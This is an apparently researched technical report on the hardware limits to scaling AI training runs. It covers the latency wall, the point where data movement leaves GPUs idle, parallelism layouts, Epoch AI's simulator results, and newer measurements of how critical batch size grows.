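The report applies this to a cluster of 300 million H100s that splits each matrix 2,000 ways across both dimensions. Each exchange involves the square root of 2,000, or about 45 GPUs. With an average of 2.75 participating GPUs per node, they occupy about 16 nodes. The delay per multiplication is 7.4 + 2 × (1.65 + 20), or about 50 microseconds, so the eight multiplications in a layer take about 400 microseconds. The largest possible run falls to 7e30 FLOP. The fixed term of 7.4 microseconds looks too low, since a footnote lists 4.5 for the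 multiplication and 6.8 for starting the exchange, a total of 11.3. Using 11.3 would lengthen the delay by only 8 percent.

On a tree network, adding chips slows each exchange somewhat. Larger runs need more chips, so this slowdown lowers the limit on training size. The report solves for these effects together and varies the uncertain inputs. Its 80 percent interval for the limit is 2e30 to 2e32 FLOP if batches stay at 60 million tokens, and 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP if they grow with the cube root of model size. The equations behind these intervals count four exchanges per layer, while the worked examples count eight multiplications, so the examples and the intervals don't correspond exactly.

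The report suggests ways to shorten the delays. Connecting all the nodes directly would remove the logarithm but require much more complicated wiring, and using larger nodes would reduce the number of levels in the tree. For Llama 3.1, Meta wrote its own version of NCCL, which it says can save tens of microseconds per exchange.

### Different inputs, similar answers

The August and November estimates disagree about almost every input.

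| | August, exchanges within a node | August, exchanges between nodes | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run time | 9 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Batch size (tokens) | 60 million | 60 million | 4 million |
| Multiplications in sequence per layer | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Time per multiplication | 14–15 µs | 50 µs | 9 µs |
| Time per layer | 110–120 µs | 400 µs | 36 µs |
| Layers | about 900 | about 670 | 120 |
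| Shortest step | 0.11 s | 0.3 s | 0.0043 s |
| Steps in the run | 220 million | 80 million | 1.8 billion |
| Largest model (parameters) | 700 trillion | 240 trillion | 400 trillion |
| Ceiling (FLOP) | 6e31 | 7e30 | 2e31 |

The August example that stays within a node allows three times as long for the run as the November example and uses batches 15 times as large, which together would permit a model 45 times as large. But its model has 7.5 times as many layers, and each layer takes 3.3 times as long, which together reduce that size by a factor of 25. The August model is therefore 1.8 times as large as the November one, and its ceiling is about three times as high. When exchanges run between nodes, the longer delays more than cancel the advantages, and the August ceiling drops below the November one.

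The August and November estimates appear to disagree mostly because they assume different batch sizes and depths, but the formula depends only on the ratio between the two. The November estimate assumes 33,000 tokens per batch for each layer of the model, and the August estimate assumes 67,000. The November batch size and depth both suit models of about the size that existed in 2024. The fitted trend reaches 120 layers at around 400 billion parameters, a thousandth of the size of the example model. A model with 400 trillion parameters and only 120 layers would have activations about half a million numbers wide, some 35 times the width of Falcon-180B. The trend would give it about 770 layers, and the baseline rule for batch size would give it about 84 million tokens per batch. The August inputs are therefore more realistic for a run at the latency limit. The November inputs are a convenient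 simplification that gives a similar result because the errors in batch size and depth offset each other.

The agreement between the two estimates isn't independent confirmation, because both come from Epoch AI and rely on the same A100 measurement, the Chinchilla rule and the same depth trend. If that trend is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Training on fewer tokens

Both estimates assume 20 tokens per parameter. A developer could use fewer, which would mean fewer steps and let a larger model fit into the same three months. Epoch AI considers this option in the November article and rejects it because an undertrained model gets less capability out of the same compute, but Epoch AI doesn't say how much less.

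A formula for the loss gives a rough answer. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training results from a chart and refitted the relationship between loss, parameters and tokens. The original fit had gone wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, and it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, in conflict with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The corrected version implies about 20:

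loss = 1.8172 + 482 / N^0.3478 + 2085 / D^0.3658

The constant is the irreducible loss. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training data grow.

If depth stays at 120 layers, latency limits only the number of training tokens, D. The number of steps that fit into three months doesn't depend on the model's width, so the developer can process about 8 quadrillion tokens with a model of any width. In the table, the number of tokens stays fixed while the model gets wider. The last column shows the compute needed to reach the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter without the latency limit.

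| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute used (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Equivalent compute at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 trillion | 20 | 2e31 | 0.0072 | 2e31 |
| 4,000 trillion | 2 | 2e32 | 0.0050 | 1.5e32 |
| 40,000 trillion | 0.2 | 2e33 | 0.0040 | 5e32 |
| Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0.0032 | 2e33 |

Undertraining by a factor of ten wastes only about a fifth of the compute. The next factor of ten wastes nearly three quarters, and no amount of widening the model gets beyond the equivalent of about 2e33 FLOP. The exchange rate gets worse, as Epoch AI says, but slowly at first. On these assumptions, the hard limit is on the number of tokens that a model of a given depth can process in the time, and training compute can exceed 2e31 FLOP.

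Undertraining helps less if larger models must also be deeper. Each step then takes longer, so fewer steps fit into the run and the number of tokens falls as the model grows. If August's model of 700 trillion parameters is scaled up with batches held at 60 million tokens, the formula gives the lowest loss at about 29 times its size. That run would use 12 times the compute, while a run following the Chinchilla rule would reach the same loss with about four times the compute. The reducible loss would fall by 0.0013, or a fifth. This fits a footnote in the August report, according to which optimizing for undertraining brought only small reductions in loss.

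Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the formula from models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and these calculations apply it to models at the wall, which are at least 15,000 times larger. The formula is also inaccurate for runs with very few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five reconstructed runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit because the losses were unusually high, in some cases 70 percent above those of models with similar compute. The 40,000-trillion-parameter model and the best of the deeper models, which has about 0.3 tokens per parameter, are both in this range and would probably do worse than the formula predicts. The gain from moderate undertraining at fixed depth is more credible because that model has 2 tokens per parameter, which is above this range.

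## The scale at which data movement leaves chips idle (November 2024)

At scales well below the latency wall, chips already spend much of their time waiting for data. A chip can calculate only as fast as numbers arrive from its own memory and from other chips, and spreading a run over more chips gives each chip less arithmetic to do for every number it receives. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled these delays on Nvidia's H100 GPUs and estimate that utilization drops sharply at about 2e28 FLOP.

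### Arithmetic per byte

A chip can move data and do arithmetic at the same time, so moving data slows it down only if it takes longer than the arithmetic. *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, defines an operation's arithmetic intensity as the number of FLOP performed divided by the number of bytes moved. If this is lower than the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its bandwidth, the arithmetic units are idle for part of the operation.

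At 8-bit precision, where each number takes one byte, an H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10¹⁵ multiply-adds of two FLOP each. Its main memory moves 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the chip must perform about 299 multiply-adds per byte moved to stay busy.

Multiplying a matrix of I × K numbers by one of K × J numbers takes I × J × K multiply-adds. The chip reads both matrices and writes the result, which moves IK + KJ + IJ bytes. The arithmetic and the data movement take equally long when

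1/I + 1/J + 1/K = 1/299

For square matrices, this gives sides of about 896. Halving the sides to 448 cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip would be busy at most half the time.

If one dimension is much shorter than the other two, it alone sets the ratio. In training, this dimension is usually the number of tokens a chip processes at once, and an H100 then needs about 300. The threshold is the same at 16-bit precision, because the arithmetic runs at half the speed and each number takes twice as many bytes.

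Links between chips are slower than memory, so chips that exchange data over them need larger matrices to stay busy. How To Scale Your Model describes two chips that each perform 1.97 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and share a link of 45 gigabytes per second. They split a matrix multiplication along its inner dimension, K, which leaves each with a partial answer that it must send to the other. Both chips stay busy only if K exceeds 8,755. Processing more tokens at once doesn't help, because each extra token increases arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion.

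### Why larger runs mean smaller pieces

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute, and so a hundred times as many chips to finish training in the same three months. On the baseline assumption, its batches are about 2.2 times as large, so each gradient step involves about 22 times as much arithmetic. Spread over a hundred times as many chips, that leaves each chip with about 22 percent as much arithmetic per step. The model is also about 1.9 times as deep, and a longer pipeline needs more microbatches to keep it full, so a single matrix multiplication on one chip shrinks to about 12 percent of its former size.

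The shape of each piece affects the traffic, as does its size. For a given number of chips, the traffic inside and between them is roughly proportional to 1/I + 1/J + 1/K, where the letters now stand for the dimensions of one chip's piece. For a piece of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, the sum is 0.003. A piece of 100 × 1,000 × 10,000 contains the same amount of arithmetic, but its sum is 0.0111, so it needs 3.7 times as much traffic. Splitting the work along only one dimension produces thin slices like this, so splitting it along all three requires less traffic.

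The table gives the traffic each kind of parallelism causes. N is the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens, L the number of layers and w the width of the activations. The inner width between a layer's two multiplications is f, usually 4w, and x is the number of parts the method splits the work into.

| Method | Numbers received per gradient step, whole cluster | Growth of traffic with x |
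|---|---|---|
| Data | 2N(x − 1) | Proportional |
| Tensor, at high degrees | about 8LB√(wfx) | Square root |
| Pipeline | 2Bw(x − 1) | Proportional |
| Expert | 2Bw(L − 1)(x − 1)/x | Almost none |

Tensor traffic grows with the square root of the degree of tensor parallelism because, at high degrees, developers can cut each weight matrix along both dimensions. The Falcon run split its matrices only eight ways, and at such low degrees cutting along one dimension works just as well. Expert traffic levels off because a token that uses one expert per layer is sent at most once between layers, and the same transfer can take it to the next pipeline stage.

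Mixing the methods keeps traffic down, as in the Falcon run, and the growth rates in the table determine the best mix. For a dense model, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that data and pipeline parallelism should each grow as the fourth root of the number of GPUs, and tensor parallelism as the square root. With 16 times as many GPUs, a developer would double both data and pipeline parallelism and quadruple tensor parallelism. Each kind of traffic would then double, whereas raising data parallelism alone would multiply data-parallel traffic by 16.

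Even the best mix only slows the decline in utilization. With 16 times as many GPUs and the same model and batch, each GPU does a sixteenth as much arithmetic as before but still receives an eighth as much data. A cluster already limited by its network would run eight times as fast, at half its previous utilization.

Measurements on real clusters show a similar decline. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch of 32 text sequences on 2 to 32 nodes of eight H100s, using the best layout they could find for each cluster size. Utilization fell from 40 percent to below 15 percent, somewhat worse than the 20 percent that halving it with every 16-fold increase in GPUs would have given. Because the model and batch were so small, 256 GPUs were enough to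 cause this drop. A frontier run keeps many more chips busy because its matrices and batches are much larger.

### The smallest efficient piece

To find the largest efficient run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph first calculate how small each chip's share of the work can get before the chip sits idle waiting for data. They assume the same pipeline schedule as for the latency limit on efficient training, with one stage per layer and twice as many microbatches as layers. Each chip holds a square block of a layer's weights, s numbers on a side, and multiplies it by groups of g tokens. They leave out traffic from pipeline and expert parallelism, which is small compared with traffic from tensor parallelism.

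The network determines s. For each group of tokens, the chip's six multiplications take 6s²g multiply-adds in total. The chip also takes part in four all-reduces with the chips that hold neighboring blocks. In each it receives about two numbers for every number in an s × g matrix, which adds up to 8sg. Arithmetic and traffic take equally long when

6s²g / arithmetic speed = 8sg / network speed

s = (4/3) × arithmetic speed / network speed

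The number of tokens cancels out, as in the example with two chips.

Memory determines g. After each group, the chip adds the new weight gradient to a running total, which means reading s² numbers and writing s² back. The corresponding multiplication takes s²g multiply-adds. If reading and writing each get half of the memory bandwidth, the balance is

g = arithmetic speed / (half of memory bandwidth)

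Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply this to a DGX H100, Nvidia's server with eight H100s. They treat the server as one chip because the links between servers are the slowest part of the system. At 16-bit precision, the server performs 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second and receives 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second over the network. Its memory can read 6.7 × 10¹² numbers per second while writing at the same rate. The smallest efficient block is therefore 26,400 numbers on a side, and the smallest efficient group is 591 tokens.

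These sizes limit how many servers can work on a model. Each weight matrix divides into wf/s² blocks, the batch supports B/(2Lg) copies of the model, and there are L pipeline stages. A layer contains two matrices, so N = 2Lwf. Multiplying the three degrees together gives

servers = B × N / (4 × L × s² × g)

The number of useful servers grows in proportion to N, but the compute the run needs grows with its square. Under the Chinchilla rule a dense model needs 60N² multiply-adds, which is the same as 120N² FLOP. Setting this equal to what the servers can do at full speed in the time available gives the largest efficient model:

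N = (B / L) × arithmetic speed × run time / (240 × s² × g)

With batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, N is about 12.6 trillion parameters, and 120N² is 1.9e28 FLOP. (Epoch AI gives about 15 trillion for the same limit.)

The layout would have 100 pipeline stages and 34 copies of the model, with each weight matrix cut into 91 blocks. That would take about 310,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s. At the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per GPU-hour, using them for three months would cost about $19 billion.

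A server would finish one multiplication of this size in about 104 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that Falcon-180B's multiplications took about a millisecond each, so there was still room to make the pieces smaller. This limit is far below the 3e30 FLOP that latency alone allows for efficient training because that figure assumes multiplications as short as 9 microseconds, rather than 104.

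A developer could avoid the memory limit by keeping the weights and their gradients in SRAM, the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. A server's SRAM would have to hold 4s² numbers, or 2.8 billion for a DGX H100, but it holds only 487 million. In a SuperPOD, where Nvidia connects servers with links 4.5 times as fast, the smallest efficient block is 5,900 numbers on a side. The weights then fit into SRAM, and groups can be as small as 16 tokens. Based on bandwidth alone, the limit would rise to 1e34 FLOP, but latency would limit efficient training to about 3e30 FLOP.

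### Why the H100's limit is below the A100's

Substituting the expressions for s and g into the formula for N, and squaring the result to get compute, shows how the limit depends on the hardware:

limit ∝ network speed⁴ × memory bandwidth² / arithmetic speed⁴

This limit holds as long as the weights stay in main memory. Chips with faster arithmetic lower it, because they must do more arithmetic on each number they receive to stay busy, so the computation can't be split into such small pieces.

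| Server | Multiply-adds per second | Network (numbers per second) | Memory (numbers per second, each way) | Block side s | Tokens g | Bandwidth limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (V100) | 5.0e14 | 2.5e10 | 1.8e12 | 26,700 | 278 | 1e27 |
| DGX A100 | 1.25e15 | 1.0e11 | 3.1e12 | 16,700 | 401 | 3e28 |
| DGX H100 | 3.96e15 | 2.0e11 | 6.7e12 | 26,400 | 591 | 2e28 |
| DGX H100 in a SuperPOD | 3.96e15 | 9.0e11 | 6.7e12 | 5,900 | 16 | 1e34 |

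From the V100 server to the A100 server, the network became four times as fast and arithmetic became 2.5 times as fast, and the limit rose about twentyfold. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic became 3.2 times as fast, but the network became only twice as fast and memory 2.2 times as fast. The formula therefore puts the H100's limit at 2⁴ × 2.2² / 3.2⁴, or about three quarters, of the A100's. The H100 is still the better chip for such a run, because even at 80 percent of its peak speed it does about 2.5 times as much work as an A100 at full speed.

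Fernandez and colleagues found the same effect in practice. An identical workload, run with the best layout for each chip, reached 60 percent utilization on A100s and 41 percent on H100s. They attribute the difference to arithmetic speed growing faster than bandwidth, so that computation takes less time and less of the communication can overlap with it. The imbalance persisted with the B200 of 2024. According to Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025), arithmetic speed grew 7.2-fold from the A100 to the B200, while bandwidth between nodes only doubled.

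The fourth powers make the limit sensitive to small errors in the specifications. If the network delivered 80 percent of its rated speed, the limit would fall to 41 percent of the calculated value. How To Scale Your Model reports that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85 percent of their rated arithmetic speed. That shortfall would roughly double the limit, because slower chips need less data per second. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones throughout would double all three speeds and so raise the limit fourfold, provided that gradients and activations were also sent and stored in 8 bits.

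### The full simulator

The formula covers one bottleneck at a time and holds batch size and depth constant, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also wrote a simulator that combines the constraints. It takes an amount of training compute and derives the number of parameters and tokens from the Chinchilla rule, the batch size from the one-sixth-power rule, and the depth from the trend in Hoffmann and colleagues' models.

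For each cluster size, the program tries every way to combine the kinds of parallelism and assign them to the levels of the network. The two default levels are NVLink inside a node and InfiniBand between nodes. For H100s, these provide 900 and 100 gigabytes per second per GPU, counting both directions. The program keeps the fastest layout and looks for the smallest cluster that finishes in three months.

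The time for one step is approximately

step time = delays + gradient exchange + max(arithmetic, other traffic) / (1 − pipeline bubble)

The maximum reflects the assumption that the chips can calculate while activations move between them. The simulator estimates arithmetic time by checking the bandwidth at several levels of memory inside the GPU and adding a fixed delay for each multiplication. It uses clock speeds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured under realistic workloads, because GPUs slow down as they heat up.

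The fastest layout depends on the bottleneck. When memory is the bottleneck, tensor parallelism is fastest because it can split a matrix along two dimensions. When network bandwidth is the bottleneck, pipeline parallelism is best for smaller runs because it moves the least data per degree of parallelism, and tensor parallelism is best for larger ones because its data movement grows only with the square root of that degree. When latency is the bottleneck, data parallelism is fastest because it incurs the network delay only twice per batch, while tensor parallelism incurs it several times in every layer.

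Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place the cliff where utilization drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. The 80 percent threshold is a convention, since the simulated curves decline gradually.

| GPU | Formula, bandwidth only, dense (FLOP) | Simulator, dense (FLOP) | Simulator, sparse (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1e27 | 3e27 | 2e27 |
| A100 | 3e28 | 3e28 | 2e29 |
| H100 | 2e28 | 2e28 | 7e28 |

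The close match between the formula and the simulator shows that the formula's simplifications cause little error. It doesn't test the formula's assumptions about batch size, depth and data, because the simulator makes the same ones.

The sparse models are mixture-of-experts models, and their results depend on further guesses. The simulator lets the sparsity factor, the ratio of all parameters to those used for a given token, grow in proportion to the model's width, starting from 8 at the width of GPT-3. It assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters that a given token doesn't use, and lets the batch size grow with the square root of the sparsity factor. By the formula, this growth in batch size exactly offsets the harm from having fewer tokens for each expert. The limits for the A100 and H100 are probably higher partly because, at the same compute, a sparse model uses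 fewer parameters per token and so has fewer layers on the fitted trend. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list the best amount of data for sparse models and the effect of sparsity on batch size as open questions.

*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) uses a public version of the simulator to estimate the largest training run that would have been possible with the GTX 580, the Nvidia graphics card used to train the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. Some of the specifications, including the latencies, were guesses. The simulated limit was 1e26 FLOP in three months at over 80 percent of sustained speed, comparable to the training of GPT-4. The run would have needed 16 million cards costing about $5 billion, with 1,024-way data, 32-way pipeline and 512-way tensor parallelism. An H100 at 16-bit precision is over 600 times as fast as a GTX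 580 at 32-bit precision, but its simulated limit is only about 200 times as high.

### Faster links and shorter delays

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph then changed the simulated hardware to see how far engineering could raise the limit. They divided every delay by ten, their generous estimate of what is achievable. They also connected all the GPUs at NVLink speed, as if the whole cluster were one node.

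| Hardware | Dense limit (FLOP) | Sparse limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 as sold | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| All delays divided by ten | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink speed everywhere | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| NVLink speed everywhere and delays divided by ten | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays divided by ten | 9e31 | 6e32 |

For dense models, shorter delays alone raise the limit 5-fold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold. Both together raise it 2,500-fold, far more than the 100-fold increase that would result if the effects simply multiplied.

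Cutting latency raises the limit much more when links are fast, because fast links allow much smaller multiplications. On an ordinary H100 cluster, the network requires multiplications that last about 100 microseconds, so removing most of a delay of a few microseconds gains little. SuperPOD links have enough bandwidth for multiplications that would take a server only 0.14 microseconds, but no multiplication can finish in less than several microseconds. Latency therefore becomes the bottleneck, and most of the extra bandwidth is wasted. With fast links, the latency formula predicts that a tenfold cut in delays will raise the limit by a factor of 100. In simulation, the limit rises by a factor of about 125, from 4e29 to 5e31. Unlimited bandwidth then adds less than a factor of two for dense models, because latency is already the main constraint.

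The combined scenario is optimistic, and even Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call it perhaps unrealistic. Overall, they judge that better interconnects will extend efficient training by at most two orders of magnitude. Money may run out before that, since a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### What the model leaves out

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made optimistic assumptions where they could, and they expect real runs to fall short of the simulated ones. The simulated GPUs never fail or slow down. In a real cluster of millions, failures would take up some of the training time, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect developers to manage this. The simulated GPUs also always have enough memory, so none has to repeat part of the forward pass during the backward pass to save space. Each GPU keeps its full InfiniBand bandwidth however large the cluster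 gets, but in practice total bandwidth often grows more slowly than the number of chips.

The simulation also omits the comparison of tokens in attention. This leaves out little arithmetic, because most passages are much shorter than the inner width f, which would be about 500,000 at the cliff. The omitted data movement could matter more. A group of 591 tokens is only a fraction of a typical passage, and comparing tokens in different groups requires fetching results from memory again, which would lower the limit.

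Fernandez and colleagues found that longer passages improved utilization. In their setup, a longer passage gave each GPU more tokens to process for the same exchange of weights and gradients. A developer at the scale where utilization falls sharply can't add tokens per GPU in this way, because the critical batch size limits the total number of tokens in a step.

For sparse models, the simulation sends each token to one expert per layer and gives every expert the same number of tokens. Uneven routing would leave some chips idle until the busiest ones finish. Using several experts per token, as many models do, would require another exchange to combine their outputs. Both would lower the limits for sparse models and leave those for dense models unchanged.

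Two simplifications make the estimate too low. The simulator assumes that chips can't compute while copies of the model exchange gradients, although in practice much of this exchange can overlap with the backward pass. The estimate also leaves out the ability of network switches to add up numbers in transit between GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mention in a footnote that this cuts the bandwidth a GPU needs for an all-reduce by about half. Halving the traffic has the same effect as doubling the network speed, and the limit grows with the fourth power of that speed. If every all-reduce benefited fully, the H100's dense limit would rise 16-fold, to about 3e29 FLOP.

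## How far batch sizes can grow (late 2024 to 2026)

Both ceilings rise with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so they depend on how that ratio changes as runs get larger. The baseline calculation assumes that batch size grows as compute to the power 1/6, which was a conjecture when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopted it. Several groups have since measured how batch size scales, and most found faster growth. Epoch AI keeps about 2e28 FLOP as its main estimate of the utilization cliff, but calculates that the first of these results, if it holds, would move the cliff to about 3e30 FLOP.

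### How small exponents move the ceilings

The general formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give for the latency wall applies to the utilization cliff too. If batch size grows as compute to the power a, the number of layers grows as compute to the power d, and T is the ceiling when a and d are equal, then

ceiling = 3e23 × (T / 3e23)^(1/(1 − 2(a − d)))

The exponent comes from a feedback loop. A run at the latency wall of 2e31 FLOP uses 67 million times the compute of GPT-3. If a − d = 0.1, its ratio of batch size to layers is 67 million to the power 0.1, or 6 times GPT-3's, which raises the latency wall about 37-fold. A run at the new wall can use even larger batches, which raise the wall again, until it settles at about 90 times its original value.

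| a − d | Latency wall (FLOP) | Utilization cliff (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2e31 | 2e28 |
| 0.1 | 2e33 | 3e29 |
| 0.2 | 3e36 | 3e31 |
| 0.5 | None | None |

The paper's appendix also gives about 3e36 FLOP for a difference of 0.2. (Starting from the unrounded wall of 2.3e31 gives 4e36.) Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that a run of 3e36 FLOP would take more energy than the world uses in a year, so latency would no longer matter in practice. At a difference of 0.5, the chain of layer computations stops getting longer as runs grow, and the ceilings disappear.

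The trend in Hoffmann and colleagues' models gives a d of about 0.135. If batch size grows as compute to the power *a* = 0.235, then *a* − *d* is 0.1. A change of only a few tenths in *a* separates harmless limits from decisive ones.

### Tokens matter more than model size

The first new measurement appeared a few days before Epoch AI's article. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained five transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They used Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, to turn gradients into weight updates. For each model, they recorded the loss reached with small batches of 256 sequences (131,000 tokens) on a Chinchilla-sized amount of text. They then counted the steps larger batches needed to reach the same loss, after tuning the learning rate, momentum and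 other settings. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20 percent more tokens than perfect scaling would.

It grew from about 0.4 million tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. In the form that Epoch AI uses, with D for the number of training tokens, the fit is

critical batch size = 17.75 × D^0.47

Under the Chinchilla rule, this means growth as compute to the power 0.235. (*Power Lines* quotes the same law with a factor of 22.91, which comes from a separate fit to one model of 302 million parameters.)

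In those runs, model size and data grew together, so Zhang and colleagues ran two more sets to separate their effects. With the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, going from 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters raised the critical batch size by only about 20 percent. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, going from 0.28 to 4 times the Chinchilla amount of data raised it about 3.5-fold, according to their fit. It made little difference whether they enlarged a model by adding width or depth, or whether they trained on passages of 512 or 4,096 tokens.

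The second result is hard to reconcile with the baseline's underlying conjecture that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' loss formula implies that the 14-fold increase in data would cut the reducible loss of a 302-million-parameter model by 38 percent. Under the conjecture, the critical batch size would then be 1.6 times as large, less than half the measured increase. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the formula was fitted to models trained on other text.

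*Power Lines*, by researchers at the chip company Cerebras, also found that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens, whatever the model size. The researchers trained models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, using AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The learning rate normally has to reach its minimum on the last step, but nobody knows in advance at which step a model will reach a target loss. So they trained at each batch size for several lengths, fitted a curve of loss against tokens, and used it to estimate how many tokens each batch size would need to reach the target. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes the critical batch size in both sets of results as growing with roughly the square root of the number of tokens.

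Overtraining therefore adds much less latency than the baseline suggests. If a developer keeps compute fixed but uses ten times as many tokens per parameter, the run processes 3.2 times as many tokens with a model that has about 27 percent fewer layers. If batch size depended only on compute, the chain of layer computations would be 2.3 times as long. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, the batch also grows by 70 percent, so the chain is only 1.35 times as long. *Power Lines* goes further and finds that small, overtrained models can offer the best trade-off between training time and compute.

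### Critical and optimal batch sizes

Published exponents differ partly because they describe different quantities. Some describe the critical batch size, the largest batch that can reach a given loss without needing too many extra tokens. Others describe the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. In practice, very small batches do slightly worse than somewhat larger ones, although in McCandlish and colleagues' theory smaller batches always use data better, so the optimal batch is a single example. One 610-million-parameter model in *Power Lines*, with weight decay tuned at every batch size, reached a loss of 2.579 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252, 2.592 with 1,008 and 2.891 with 8,064.

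Definitions of the critical batch size also vary. McCandlish and colleagues, and *Power Lines* after them, place it where training needs twice the minimum number of tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues place it where training needs 20 percent more than the minimum. Both groups fit the same curve, on which the extra tokens grow in proportion to the batch size, so Zhang's threshold is roughly a fifth of McCandlish's. A developer who moved from Zhang's threshold to McCandlish's would use 67 percent more compute and take a third as many steps, a trade that someone with spare chips and a deadline might well accept.

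The next table compares the growth laws. Its last column applies each law to a dense run at the original cliff of 2e28 FLOP, with 258 trillion training tokens.

| Law | Quantity | Power of tokens | Power of compute | Batch at 2e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline conjecture | Critical | 0.33 | 0.17 | 27 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical (20 percent more tokens) | 0.47 | 0.24 | 105 million |
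| *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* | Optimal | 0.57 | 0.28 | 96 million |
| DeepSeek | Optimal | 0.69 | 0.33 | 530 million |

*Power Lines* also has an exponent for the optimal batch size, 0.38, which is the lowest of the measured ones.

The exponent of 0.57 comes from *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, which reanalyzes a public set of AdamW training runs. It models the loss as a constant plus three terms, one that shrinks with model size, one with batch size and one with the number of steps. For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch reduces the second term but leaves fewer steps, which increases the third. The best batch size balances the two, and how fast it grows with the number of tokens depends on how quickly each of them shrinks. Because the fit can also use runs with poorly chosen batch sizes, 28 percent of the runs are enough to recover nearly the same exponent. The fitted constant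 is about zero, which is clearly wrong because it implies that text can be predicted perfectly, but this affects the estimated role of model size more than that of batch size.

Fitting a power law directly to the best batch sizes is less stable. The exponent was 0.584 with all the data but fell to 0.468 without the largest token budget for each model size. Extended to 258 trillion tokens, the first fit gives a batch of about 120 million tokens and the second about 35 million, which is enough to change the ceilings by a factor of twelve before any feedback. The fit is unstable partly because the optimum is flat. According to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, batch sizes across about a fourfold range waste no more than 5 percent of the compute, so noise can easily shift the apparent best value.

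DeepSeek's law predicts the optimal batch size, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use it for the critical size. The critical size should be the larger of the two, so the substitution should be cautious. *Power Lines* finds that DeepSeek's batch sizes do lie between its own optimal and critical values over the range it plots. But DeepSeek's law grows faster than Zhang and colleagues' law, passing their 20 percent threshold at about 5e20 FLOP and the batch size at which tokens double at about 2e28 FLOP. Beyond 2e28 FLOP, a batch of the size that DeepSeek's law gives as optimal would waste most of its data, so at least one of the two laws must fail before the scales to which Epoch AI extends them.

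### Growth within a run

The critical batch size changes during training, so a single figure for a whole run is an average. Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured it at different points in the training of two of the institute's open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. From each point, they continued training copies of the saved model for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical size as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes.

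The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens, in both models. The gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues had proposed as a proxy that takes little compute, was too low by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a loss surface that curves equally in all directions, and neither assumption holds for a transformer trained with Adam.

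The plateau is the best evidence against continued growth. If the critical batch size stops rising partway through a run, a longer run can raise the average only toward that level. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pattern they found is consistent with the square-root law. Their method may have caused some of the leveling off. A branch of 2 billion tokens lasts only about 120 steps at a batch size of 17 million tokens, and 60 at twice that, and the loss has to recover from the change in batch size within those steps. They acknowledge that longer branches could give larger estimates.

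Merrill and colleagues made use of the early rise by retraining the 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that they doubled twice as the critical size grew. The retrained model reached a slightly better loss than the original in 43 percent fewer steps. This has the same effect on the ceilings as a batch 1.75 times as large throughout, raising them about threefold. Some of that gain came from the original run having used smaller batches than it needed to.

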